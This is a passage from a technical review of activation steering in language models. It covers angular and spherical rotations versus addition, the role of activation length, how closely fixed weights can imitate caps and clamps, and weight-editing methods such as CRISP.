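Dang and Ngo also measured the steered text, averaging over all angles. In Qwen2.5-3B, about 24% of the characters were non-Latin under Angular Steering without the mask, compared with 0.02% under Selective Steering. Selective Steering kept perplexity below their warning level of 2.0 at every angle in every model, while both versions of Angular Steering often exceeded it. These averages favour the offset form, because offsets close to 0 or 360 degrees hardly change the activations, while the target form makes a substantial edit at every setting.

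There are two reasons to be cautious about Dang and Ngo's baselines. In their tests, Gemma-2-9B without the mask scored zero on all five benchmarks, but Vu and Nguyen reported coherent text from the same model at every angle. Dang and Ngo's scores for additive steering and unmasked Angular Steering also match to four decimal places on all four measures of the target behaviour in all eight models. Two different edits are unlikely to agree so exactly, so both baselines may have run the same code.

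To find out which change mattered, Dang and Ngo ran the target form at the layers they had selected, and it had almost no effect on the target behaviour. They take this as proof that preserving length is essential. However, they chose the best angle for their own method and then used the same number as the target. If an activation starts at 50 degrees, an offset of 200 moves it to 250 degrees, while a target of 200 moves it to 200 degrees. For a fair test, they would have needed to search for the best target angle separately.

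The evidence for the choice of layers is stronger. When every condition used the offset matrix, steering at the selected layers changed the target behaviour more often than steering at all layers, the early half, the late half or a random half. Again, though, the angle was the one that worked best for the selected layers.

Dang and Ngo choose the layers once, before the model runs, so the choice does not depend on the current activation. At each selected layer, the edit multiplies every activation by the same matrix. They record activations after each norm. If the rotation is also applied there, it can be folded exactly into the matrices that multiply the norm's output.

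## What keeping the norm fixed does to the output

Adding a steering vector changes both the direction and the length (norm) of an activation, and one strength setting controls both changes. At a given strength, short activations turn further than long ones, so the effect depends on how much lengths vary. Aparin and Gaintseva measured this variation in seven models, three quarters of the way through each. The table gives the standard deviation of the length as a percentage of its mean for four of them.

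| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 9% | 126% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* found similarly low variation in norm, 2.5% to 7.3%, for the last token in four models, so it treats activations as points on a sphere. This approximation holds for the last prompt token in Llama and Qwen models, but not in Gemma 2. It also fails when all prompt tokens are included, because the first token's activation in Llama and Qwen models has a much larger norm than the rest. That token acts as an attention sink, which attention heads attend to by default.

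Activation lengths also grow with depth and differ between models. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, tried adding vectors of length up to 180 in Gemma and Qwen models but only up to 20 in Llama. A steering strength chosen for one model is therefore a poor guide to the strength to use in another.

Another argument for fixing the length is that adding a large vector can make an activation longer than any the model produced in training. Fixing the length prevents this, but a large rotation can still give the activation a direction unlike any in training.

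### How length reaches the output

Suppose the stream holds (0, 5) and the steering vector is (6, 3). Addition gives (6, 8), which has length 10, and restoring the original length gives (3, 4). RMSNorm removes this difference in length, so the next layer receives the same input and writes the same output, say (3, −4), in both cases.

| | Addition | Addition, then original length |
|---|---|---|
| After the edit | (6, 8) | (3, 4) |
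| Direction | 53° | 53° |
| After the next layer writes | (9, 4) | (6, 0) |
| Direction | 24° | 0° |

The same output turns the longer vector by 29 degrees and the shorter one by 53. The next layer therefore receives a different input in each run, and the runs diverge from there.

Multiplying the residual stream by β at every token is equivalent to dividing everything later layers write by β, so the change of scale can be folded into the weights. With β = 1.2, this is equivalent to reducing later layers' outputs to 83% of their usual size.

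The length of the residual stream vector has no effect after the last block, because only the final norm and the output matrix remain. Earlier in the model, length matters more when later layers add a lot relative to what is already in the stream. It is unclear whether a longer vector is better, because later layers then change the steered direction less, even when their changes would have been useful corrections.

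Some methods, such as Angular Steering, edit the normalised copy of the residual stream that a layer reads, and the layer then uses the edited copy without normalising it again. If the query and key projections have no biases, doubling that copy at every token doubles both the queries and the keys, so the attention scores quadruple. The case for preserving length is therefore stronger for these edits than for edits to the residual stream itself.

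### Six edits at matched angles

Aparin and Gaintseva compared six edits to the residual stream that differ in how they affect an activation's angle and length. Let s be a concept direction of length 1, computed as a difference of means from 256 pairs of examples. The concept score is the cosine between an activation and s.

| Edit | What it does to h | Keeps the length | Same score at every token |
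|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | adds αs | no | no |
| Rescaled addition | adds αs, then restores the length | yes | no |
| Matched addition | adds αs, with α chosen for each token to reach score γ | no | yes |
| Spherical | rotates h towards or away from s to reach score γ | yes | yes |
| Fixed angular step | rotates h towards s by a set angle | yes | no |
| Scaled spherical | reaches score γ, then multiplies the length by β | only if β = 1 | yes |

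They tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets. They steered every token at a single layer, 75% of the way through the model. For the three edits that don't fix the score at each token, they searched for the strength at which the average score matched the target. They measured side effects by perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

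To check where the concepts are encoded, they also trained linear probes on the raw activations, on the activations scaled to length 1 (which leaves only their direction), and on the lengths alone. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the accuracy of the first two probes differed by at most 0.9 percentage points. The probes on length alone scored between 45% and 58%, near the 50% expected from guessing. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes classified movie-review sentiment in SST-2 with 92.5% accuracy from raw activations, 92.4% from directions and 53.4% from lengths. The pattern also held in Gemma, where lengths vary most. These concepts appear to depend on direction, although a linear probe on length alone could miss a more complicated relationship.

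Two comparisons change the length while keeping the direction at the site the same, and they disagree. Rescaled addition behaved almost exactly like plain addition at every strength. Yet spherical steering had far higher perplexity than matched addition at high scores, and often lower MMLU accuracy. Matched addition gives the activation a length of

|T(h)| = |h| · √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²)

where c is the score before the edit. For an activation that starts perpendicular to s, this is an increase of 5% at γ = 0.3, 15% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.7. The extra length seems to help here, but similar lengthening made little difference to plain addition.

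Aparin and Gaintseva do not reconcile the two results, though they stress that the spread of scores across tokens matters as well as the average. Results for the fixed angular step support this, because it keeps the activation's length, as rescaled addition does, but had much higher perplexity at large strengths. The first token, which acts as an attention sink, may be part of the reason. If its activation is 50 times as long as the others, an added vector that turns ordinary tokens by 45 degrees turns the first by about 1 degree. A fixed angular step turns the first token as far as the rest, which could disrupt the many attention heads that rely on it. Nobody has tested this explanation.

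### A longer stream at the same angle

The scaled spherical edit gives the cleanest test of length, because β changes only the activation's length at the site. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over models and datasets. The last column gives the improvement on the steered task in percentage points, first with the length unchanged and then with β = 1.2.

| Target score | β = 0.9 | β = 1 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Task gain |
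|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.6 → 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 → 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.7 → 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 3.5 → 4.8 |

At a target score of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer lowers perplexity from 152 times the normal level to 84 times. This 1.8-fold improvement is the study's headline result, but at either level the model has largely lost its ability to predict ordinary English. An operator would also have no reason to steer that hard, because the task gain is smaller at 0.7 than at 0.3. At 0.3, most of the gain is available with a moderate increase in perplexity, and the activation's length hardly matters.

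The direction of the effect is consistent, however. The longest setting, β = 1.2, had the lowest perplexity in all 70 runs at a score of 0.7, in 62 of 70 at 0.5 and in 40 of 70 at 0.3. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it reduced perplexity at 0.7 from 453 to 282 times the normal level. Since 1.2 was the largest β tested, the best value may be higher.

To explain this, Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's length partly determines how much information it can carry. A strong rotation at fixed length would then use much of that length for the concept and compress everything else, and a modest increase in length would reduce that compression.

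RMSNorm removes the overall scale, so the next layer receives the same proportions whatever β is. If the hypothesis is right, a larger β must help by changing the balance between the current activation and what later layers add to it. Rotating a perpendicular activation to a score of 0.7 shrinks its other content to 71% of its original size, while later layers may write as much as before. A β of 1.4 would restore that content to full size, as matched addition does. But a larger β could also help because later layers may write poor outputs in response to the unusual direction, and a longer stream dilutes those outputs. Perplexity alone can't distinguish these explanations.

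A further experiment by Aparin and Gaintseva suggests that two edits can produce the same concept score and length but do different amounts of damage. Starting from the spherical result, they kept the score and length fixed and turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which raised perplexity by 22% to 23%. The rise was generally largest along directions in which activations normally vary most.

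The study's stated limitations are that it steered at one depth, covered few kinds of behaviour and three model families, used only difference-of-means directions, and tried four values of β. It gives no rule for choosing β. The single depth is probably the most important limitation, because the effect of the activation's length depends on how much the remaining layers add to it.

### Stability claims and unmatched strengths

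The spherical edit only partly tests the published rotation methods, so its poor results at a score of 0.7 don't directly apply to them. It rotates each activation in the plane containing that activation and the concept direction. Vu and Nguyen had already found that steering in this plane damages the model at most angles, and their own method uses a fixed plane, which usually contains much less of the activation. Spherical Steering, by You and colleagues, has a gate that leaves some activations unchanged.

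The evidence that rotation is more stable is also indirect, because few studies compare methods at matched strengths. Pham and Nguyen compared their method's perplexity with that of an additive method at its recommended strength, where the two methods had quite different effects on truthfulness. Dang and Ngo compared methods at the angle where each had the greatest effect on behaviour. These comparisons help an operator choose between complete methods, but they can't isolate the effect of preserving the norm.

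*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* compares Spherical Steering with addition in four models, but its description of the tests doesn't mention matching the strengths of the two methods. For the task of making text less toxic, the paper uses an automatic scorer to rate toxicity from 0 to 1 and GPT-2-XL to measure the perplexity of the generated text. Lower is better for both.

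| Model | Toxicity: unsteered | Addition | Spherical Steering | Perplexity: unsteered | Addition | Spherical Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.255 | 0.076 | 0.147 | 15.4 | 75.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.207 | 0.167 | 0.099 | 18.5 | 18.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.123 | 18.6 | 19.6 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.194 | 0.119 | 0.129 | 22.2 | 28.2 | 68.5 |

In Falcon, Mistral and Llama, whichever method reduced toxicity more also had higher perplexity, so the differences in perplexity could reflect steering strength alone. The two methods reduced toxicity by similar amounts only in Qwen, where rotation had more than twice the perplexity of addition. This is one case against the claim that preserving the activation's norm preserves fluency.

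The same study fitted both edits on TruthfulQA questions and then tested Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU). The gated versions shrink the whole edit when the prompt's activation is far from the examples used to fit the edit. The TruthfulQA column shows the share of answers that were both true and informative.

| Edit | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
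| Addition | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| Addition, gated | 58.6% | 48.9% | 61.6% |
| Spherical Steering | 63.5% | 1.0% | 45.5% |
| Spherical Steering, gated | 61.7% | 47.3% | 61.6% |

Without the added gate, the rotation almost eliminated correct arithmetic, while addition left about a third of it. The two edits were not matched in strength, despite their similar overall TruthfulQA scores. Spherical Steering made 86.9% of answers truthful and 76.0% informative, compared with 68.1% and 92.6% for addition, so it changed the model's behaviour more. The gate recovered nearly all the lost arithmetic accuracy for both methods, so keeping the edit off unrelated prompts mattered much more than preserving the activation's length.

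The study also found that its own method, which restores the activation's original length, performed worse on both TruthfulQA and the unrelated tests when Euclidean geometry replaced spherical geometry. But that replacement also changes how the method measures distances and chooses directions, so length may not be the cause of the worse performance.

*Steering Geometry* also compares addition and Spherical Steering, testing whether steering vectors for 20 human values have the pattern of similarities that psychological theory predicts. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation with the theory was 0.46 for addition and 0.40 for Spherical Steering. This gives no reason to expect a length-preserving edit to represent concepts more cleanly, though the measure doesn't assess text quality.

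### Angular Steering and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. Chen and colleagues tried to raise and lower it in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They counted an answer as honest if it chose the unbiased option and as sycophantic if it chose the user's suggestion. For each method, the table shows the largest shift at any strength, in percentage points, averaged over the nine pairs of model and dataset. The last column gives the rank correlation between the strength setting and the outcome.

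| Method | Honesty up | Honesty down | Sycophancy down | Sycophancy up | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 8.2 | 15.5 | 13.2 | 11.4 | −0.12 |
| Angular Steering | 2.2 | 11.8 | 2.0 | 13.2 | −0.29 |
| PCA-guided Activation Scaling | 13.5 | 18.0 | 15.4 | 14.5 | +0.92 |

Angular Steering raised honesty by only 2.2 points, compared with 8.2 for addition. But it was not generally weak, since it raised sycophancy more than addition did. Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent relationship between its angle and the model's behaviour. Their full results for Gemma suggest otherwise. These are the shares of honest answers on one of the datasets:

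| Target angle | −90° | −60° | −30° | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 14.6% | 4.9% | 3.7% | 39.0% | 4.9% | 7.3% | 12.2% | 24.4% | 34.1% |

Except at 0 degrees, honesty increases as the target moves away from 0 in either direction. The other two datasets show the same pattern in Gemma. In all three datasets, the result at 0 degrees equals the unsteered model's, although a target of 0 should have nearly the same effect as a target of 30 or −30. The software probably skipped the edit at that setting.

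If 0 degrees points towards sycophancy, as the positive direction does in Chen and colleagues' additive baseline, the most honest setting should be near 180 degrees. They tested only angles from −90 to 150 degrees, which excludes that setting. Rank correlation is also a poor measure for angles, because the effect can increase in either direction from a given angle. In Llama and Qwen, the angle made little difference on this dataset, perhaps because Chen and colleagues steered at one layer, whereas Vu and Nguyen steered before every attention and MLP layer.

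More than half of addition's average reduction in honesty comes from Gemma on one dataset, where the strongest setting left 0.9% honest answers and 45.0% sycophantic ones. The rest were neither, so the model had probably stopped answering properly. Each method's score is its largest shift at any strength, so breakdowns like this can count as successful steering.

The method that Chen and colleagues propose deliberately changes the length. It finds 100 or 150 directions along which activations for sycophantic and honest answers differ, and computes

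T(h) = μ + β²p + βq

Here μ is the average difference between the paired activations, p is the part of h − μ along the chosen directions, and q is the rest. For a fixed β, this edit is affine, but its matrix stretches some directions more than others, so it doesn't fold exactly at a single site in the residual stream.

One ablation tests the effect of length almost in isolation by replacing β² and β with β^1.5 and β^0.5. Both versions enlarge p relative to q by a factor of β, so if μ is small compared with the activation, the next layer receives nearly the same direction from each. With β = 1.8, the full version's output is about 34% longer. Its largest gain in honesty was 13.5 points, compared with 7.3 for the shorter version, and its largest reduction in sycophancy was 15.4 points, compared with 7.9. The correlation with strength was 0.92 for the full version and 0.48 for the shorter one.

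These larger shifts are to be expected, because later layers have less influence on a longer stream. They also exceed the effect of length on task scores in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, which was at most 2.5 points, though β covered a narrower range there. Judging from the percentages, each sycophancy test probably had only about 44 to 116 questions, so some of the gap between the two versions may be noise.

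## How closely fixed weights can imitate the remaining edits

Caps, clamps, switches and target-angle rotations all fail the midpoint test, so no affine map at the same site can replace them. Nobody has proved the much stronger claim that no fixed weights could produce these edits. A transformer's MLPs, attention layers and norms are nonlinear, so changing weights elsewhere in the model might create a threshold.

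The calculations in the next four subsections follow from the formulas for each edit. No published experiment appears to have tested them on a language model.

### One weight change per token

For a single token, a weight change can reproduce any edit at all. Suppose a linear layer turns x into y = Wx, and the edit then replaces y by T(y). Let δ = T(y) − y be the change. The matrix

W′ = W + δxᵀ / (x·x)

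gives W′x = y + δ = T(y), because xᵀx divided by x·x is 1. The added matrix has rank one, and it doesn't matter whether a cap, a rotation or a neural network produced δ.

The formula above matches the edit on one token but can fail on a second. The layer from the section on folding has a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). Suppose its output has a floor of 4 on the projection along r = (0.6, 0.8). The input (−1, 3) gives (5, 0), with a projection of 3, so the floor adds r. The formula adds a matrix with rows (−0.06, 0.18) and (−0.08, 0.24) to the weights, which also adds r for this input. The input (1, 2) gives (5, 5), with a projection of 7, so the floor would leave the output unchanged, but the altered layer adds 0.5r.

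Another matrix handles both tokens. Adding r wᵀ with w = (−0.4, 0.2) changes the first output by r and leaves the second unchanged. A third input, (0, 5), is the sum of the first two. Its output has a projection of 10, far above the floor, so the edit would leave it alone, but a linear layer must change it by the sum of the other two changes, which is r. A matrix with d inputs can match the edit on up to d tokens if their inputs are linearly independent. Once it matches d of them, those matches determine how it changes the output for every other token.

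Xu and colleagues call steering, LoRA and fine-tuning "dynamic weight updates". Every activation edit fits that description if the update may differ from token to token. It is harder to match an edit with one update for all tokens.

### The best affine fit

An affine map that can't match a cap exactly may still come close. How close depends on the distribution of the activations, and the calculation is simplest if that distribution is normal. For a floor on the projection r·h, we look for the affine edit whose output has the smallest mean squared difference from the floor's.

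1. Measure the projection in standard deviations from its mean, and call the result z. A floor at z = t acts on a fraction q of tokens, and changes z by g = max(0, t − z).
2. Find the slope of the best straight-line fit to g. For a normally distributed z, it equals the average slope of g (a result known as Stein's lemma). Since g has a slope of −1 on a fraction q of tokens and 0 on the rest, the average is −q. The other directions in h can't improve the fit, because whatever they contain beyond their correlation with r·h is independent of g.
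3. Find the variance of g. With φ(t) the height of the standard bell curve at t, the mean of g is tq + φ(t), and the mean of g² is (t² + 1)q + tφ(t). The variance is the second minus the square of the first.
4. Divide the variance of the fit, q², by the variance of g.

The affine edit's score is the share of the variance it recovers in the change the floor makes. An exact match would score 100%, and the best constant shift scores 0% because it matches only the average change.

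Lu and colleagues set the floor for activation capping at the 25th percentile, which gives q = 0.25, t = −0.674 and φ(t) = 0.318. The means of g and g² are both 0.149 to three places, so the variance of g is 0.149 − 0.022 = 0.127. The share is 0.0625 / 0.127, or about 49%.

The fitted edit has matrix I − q rrᵀ, so it is partial ablation with λ = q, plus a constant vector along r. Here it removes a quarter of the component along r from every token and then raises the average. It compares with the real floor as follows, in standard deviations.

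| Projection before the edit (z) | Change made by the floor | Change made by the affine fit |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | +2.33 | +0.90 |
| −2 | +1.33 | +0.65 |
| −1 | +0.33 | +0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.35 |

The fit makes less than half the correction at −3, where the floor is most needed, and it lowers projections that were well above the floor. It is therefore less useful than its 49% score suggests if the floor is meant to catch extreme cases.

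Setting a ReLU feature to zero gives the mirror image of the same formula, because the feature's value is also zero on one side of a threshold and rises linearly on the other. Clamping the feature to any other value c only adds a constant, so the share is the same. If the feature fires on 1% of tokens, t is 2.33 standard deviations from the mean, the variance of g is 0.0021, and the share is 0.0001 / 0.0021, or about 5%. On a token whose pre-activation is 3 standard deviations above the mean, the feature's value is 0.67, and the affine fit subtracts 0.03.

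| Share of tokens on which the edit acts | Variance recovered by the best affine edit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |

Fixed weights imitate an edit less closely the more rarely it triggers. The same matrix applies to every token, so when 99% of tokens need no change, the least-squares fit changes almost nothing. A floor that nearly every token falls below is easier to match because the edit is almost affine. The English limit for activation capping may be such a floor in some other languages.

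These percentages depend heavily on the normal distribution, and sparse features may be far from normal. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is 10 on the 1% of tokens where it fires, and on the rest it is equally often −4 and −2. The best affine fit to zeroing the feature then recovers 63% of the variance. It removes 6.3 of the value of 10 from the tokens that fire, and moves every other token by about half a unit. The fit works this well because the firing value is far from the other two, so an affine function can partly separate them without a threshold. The 5% figure is therefore a fair warning about rare triggers, but an engineer would have to measure the figure for a particular feature.

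### A cap as one hidden unit

With a single ReLU, the fit becomes exact. A hidden unit in a plain MLP takes a weighted sum of its input, adds a bias, applies ReLU, and adds the result times an output vector to the stream. The floor can be written as

T(h) = h + r · ReLU(τ − r·h)

which is one such unit, with input weights −r, bias τ and output vector r. An upper cap uses input weights r, bias −τ and output vector −r.

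A ReLU clamp needs one unit and a constant:

T(h) = h + cd − d · ReLU(w·h + b)

The unit has the encoder's weights and bias, and its output vector is −d, so it subtracts the feature's current contribution. The constant cd is added to the MLP's output bias. Each clamped feature needs its own unit. The gate-and-reflection part of Pham and Nguyen's method also takes a single unit.

*Constitutional adapters* (2026) trains steering vectors of this kind. The added vector has a fixed direction, and its length at each token is a ReLU function of the residual stream, with trained weights and a trained bias. A floor is the special case in which the weights point along −r and the added vector points along r. The design comes from Heyman and Vandeputte, who showed that it can capture the effect of a system prompt.

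Fixed weights can produce a cap or a ReLU clamp exactly in a network that has a plain ReLU layer at the right place, reading the raw activation. The stronger of the two claims is therefore false for such a network.

### Why real transformers resist the construction

Today's language models don't have such a layer where the edit acts. If the edit acts on the stream just before an MLP and an engineer adds the unit to that MLP, the correction arrives with the MLP's output, after the MLP's other units have read the uncorrected stream. If the edit acts just after the MLP, the unit would have to read a sum that includes the MLP's own output, which doesn't exist yet. An exact match requires adding a small layer where the edit acts, which is close to keeping the steering code.

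RMSNorm also limits how closely an MLP can imitate a floor, because it removes differences in scale between activations. With a floor of 4, (5, 0) has a projection of 3 and needs a correction of r, while (10, 0) has a projection of 6 and needs none. RMSNorm with gains of 1 turns both into (1.41, 0), so the MLP must return the same output for both, however many hidden units it has.

Aparin and Gaintseva's measurements showed that activations vary in length, which makes the match worse. The norm divides each token by a number that depends on its length, and the unit's fixed weights can compensate well only if that number is about the same for every token. For a token twice the typical length, the floor is effectively twice as high. If the floor is 4 and such a token has a projection of 6, the unit receives a projection of 3 and adds an unneeded correction of 1.

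If some direction in the stream always held the value k, the unit could switch on at the right tokens. The norm would turn k into k/RMS(h), and the unit could compare that with the normalised projection, which is divided by the same number. The unit's output would still be too small by a factor of RMS(h), and a ReLU unit can't correct this because it can't multiply by a number that changes from token to token.

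Most current MLPs are also gated. In the form that Adila and colleagues analyse, which Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use, a hidden unit returns a product of two readings of its input x:

φ(u·x) · (v·x)

For the unit to act as a ReLU unit, its second factor would have to be 1 for every token. This requires a bias, as does the threshold τ, and Llama has no biases. In addition, φ is usually a smooth curve, while ReLU has a sharp corner. Llama's φ, SiLU, differs from ReLU by at most 0.28, and making the input weights k times larger and the output weights k times smaller reduces this maximum to 0.28/k. Fixed weights can therefore approximate the corner as closely as numerical precision allows, but can't reproduce it exactly.

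Edits that jump have a different problem. ReLU networks are continuous, so no finite set of units reproduces a switch, a JumpReLU clamp or the mask in adaptive angular steering at every point. A steep ramp comes close. For the switch that adds 2r whenever the projection p is below 4, two units give

2r · [ReLU(4 − p) − ReLU(3.99 − p)] / 0.01

This equals 2r below 3.99 and zero from 4 upwards. It is wrong only for projections between 3.99 and 4, so the error is undetectable if no token lands there. It requires output weights of 200, which also magnify rounding errors. A JumpReLU clamp needs one ordinary unit and one ramp.

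Top-k features are harder to imitate because the threshold changes from token to token. A feature is active only if its pre-activation is among the k largest, so the network would first have to find the k-th largest pre-activation for each token. A deep enough ReLU network could compute that value, since it is continuous and piecewise linear, but it would need the pre-activation of every feature in the autoencoder, and it still couldn't exactly reproduce the jump at the threshold.

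Fixed weights cannot exactly reproduce edits that involve a length, for another reason. A finite ReLU network is piecewise linear, whereas the length of (x, 1) is √(x² + 1), which curves everywhere. In a plane, however, a few units can approximate length well. Eight ReLU units that read directions 45 degrees apart, with their outputs added and scaled, give the length of any vector in the plane to within 4%, and more units reduce the error further. A target-angle rotation writes in a fixed direction and needs only that length, so a small MLP that read the raw stream could imitate it well.

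### What the first-order equivalence covers

One can also train the weights instead of constructing them by hand. The theory most often cited for this is Adila and colleagues' first-order equivalence between steering and fine-tuning for gated MLPs. If steering changes the MLP's input h by a small amount Δh, the products W_g h and W_u h, from the "gate" and "up" matrices, change by W_gΔh and W_uΔh, and the output changes in proportion. Fine-tuning those two matrices changes the same products by (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h, which have the same form. Fine-tuning the output matrix as well adds a term, (ΔW_d)m, where m is the vector of hidden values. Steering the MLP's input leaves out this term, but steering its output can supply it.

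A fixed weight edit ΔW_g matches the activation edit Δh at every token only if (ΔW_g)h = W_gΔh for every h. When Δh = Ah, setting ΔW_g = W_gA meets this condition, which is exact folding again. No fixed matrix meets it when Δh comes from a cap.

"First-order" therefore describes the size of the change, not whether the edit has a gate. Weakening an edit makes the MLP's response closer to linear, but a cap at half strength is still a nonlinear function of the activation. Halving its strength halves both the change it makes and the error of the best affine fit, so the affine edit still recovers 49% of the variance.

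The experiments trained edits to match the results of fine-tuning, rather than training weights to match a given edit. In Llama-3.2-1B, linear edits to the residual stream after every block averaged 0.2 points below full fine-tuning across six benchmarks, while LoRA averaged 2.2 points below. In Qwen 3 4B, LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 0.8 points. Adding a nonlinearity to the edits made little difference. After instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 11.0% with linear edits, 11.3% with nonlinear edits and 11.5% with full fine-tuning, with standard errors of about 0.5. In reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems, linear edits scored 84.3% and nonlinear edits 84.7%.

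Those results suggest that a gate is seldom needed for ordinary task training. They are poor evidence about capping, which is meant to leave most tokens unchanged. Adila and colleagues also acknowledge that they mainly report accuracy rather than side effects, and that their gains combine the choice of site with steering at every layer, so the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

Two other papers work in the opposite direction, translating weight changes into steering vectors, and find the same limits. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) took one gradient step on a true-or-false task in Qwen2.5-0.5B and averaged the resulting change in activations over examples. At late layers, this average had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with a steering vector built separately from labelled statements, a result they call preliminary. They also found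 that random changes to the weights had a roughly linear effect on the loss only at a scale of about one ten-thousandth, and that larger changes were destructive.

*First-Order Steering* gives two bounds on what such an average loses. One grows with the square of the steering strength and with the curvature of the model's response. The other limits the error from replacing per-token shifts with a single vector to at most ½L²Q², where L is the largest distance between two of the sampled activations and Q is the fastest rate at which the shift changes with the activation. A bound of this kind would not limit the error for a switch, because a switch's shift changes infinitely fast at the threshold.

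### Training one model to copy another

The direct test would be to run a model with a clamp or a cap, train an adapter on a second copy to imitate the edited model, and compare the two token by token. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest study, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), tested constant vectors. It added one to a "teacher" model and trained a "student" copy on the text the teacher wrote. The vectors included random ones, directions from a sparse autoencoder and ones for traits such as happiness or pirate speech. With LoRA, the student always learned a shift aligned with the teacher's vector, even when the teacher wrote only number sequences. Under full fine-tuning, the effect was weaker and less consistent. In the main experiments, plain gradient descent failed to install the vector because a few LoRA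 parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates. Adam, the usual optimizer, succeeded because it rescales each parameter's updates.

An adapter can learn a constant shift from the outputs alone. Blank and colleagues attribute this to the edit's linearity, which gives the training signal a small but consistent component along the vector. Under a cap, that component would be present only at tokens where the cap had acted, and a student might learn a weak constant shift instead of a threshold. Their main measure could not distinguish these outcomes because it averages the student's shift over many prompts. A test of capping would have to measure the shift separately above and below the limit.

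### CRISP: suppressing features by fine-tuning

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) tries to make a model forget one topic by permanently changing its weights, using a sparse autoencoder as a guide. It changes the weights because anyone who has the model file can delete a run-time clamp. The method has two stages.

1. Run the model on a target set of texts about the topic and on a set of harmless texts from the same field. Select the features that are active on many more tokens in the target set, and keep those that are also much stronger there.
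2. Train LoRA adapters with a loss that has three parts. The first penalises the selected features' values on the target texts. The second penalises any change in the residual stream on the harmless texts, compared with the original model. The third does the same at the last layer for 20 example sentences related to the topic, to keep the writing fluent.

The autoencoder is needed only during training. Afterwards the adapters can be merged, and the result is an ordinary model.

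The table gives the results on a biosecurity benchmark. The target score is accuracy on questions that the model should no longer be able to answer, where guessing gives 25%. RMU is the fine-tuning method from the section on clamping. A language model rated fluency from 0 to 2 on text about the topic and closely related topics.

| Model | Method | Target questions | Harmless biology | MMLU | Fluency |
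|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

CRISP kept more of the harmless biology knowledge than RMU in both models, at a similar level of forgetting. Fluency still dropped noticeably. Each method's result comes from the best of 200 settings on validation questions.

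One fixed set of weights lowered the target score a great deal and the neighbouring score very little. The adapters sit in several layers with nonlinear steps between them, so their combined effect can differ between kinds of text in a way that the effect of one affine map cannot. This is a reason to doubt that the limits of an affine map at a single site apply to whole models.

CRISP differs from a clamp to zero, which removes the feature wherever it fires. CRISP trains the model to leave its processing of the harmless texts unchanged, even where a selected feature is active on them. Ashuach and colleagues compared their method with two other ways of fine-tuning, but not with a run-time clamp. Training against an encoder's output can also leave part of the concept in the activation even when the encoder returns zero. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may persist elsewhere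 in the model, and that resistance to adversarial extraction is an open problem.

### Equal outputs from different computations

An adapter that gave the same answers as a capped model on every test question might still reach them differently. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show how different two successful edits can be.

They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. One part of the state, a hidden bit, depends on the order of the moves. They then edited the activation at the token that recorded this bit, without changing the visible text. If the model computes from the stored value, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases for one set of rules and 91% for another, against about 2% for edits of the same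 rank in random directions. When they kept the edited state and changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly.

For the first set of rules, a standard steering vector was also built by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that showed the task correctly. It produced the desired next state in 64% of held-out cases. The vector differed from the first edit inside the model, although its answers alone made it look like a somewhat weaker version of that edit. It was 2.2 times as large, and its median cosine similarity with the first edit was only 0.25. At most 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that stored the state.

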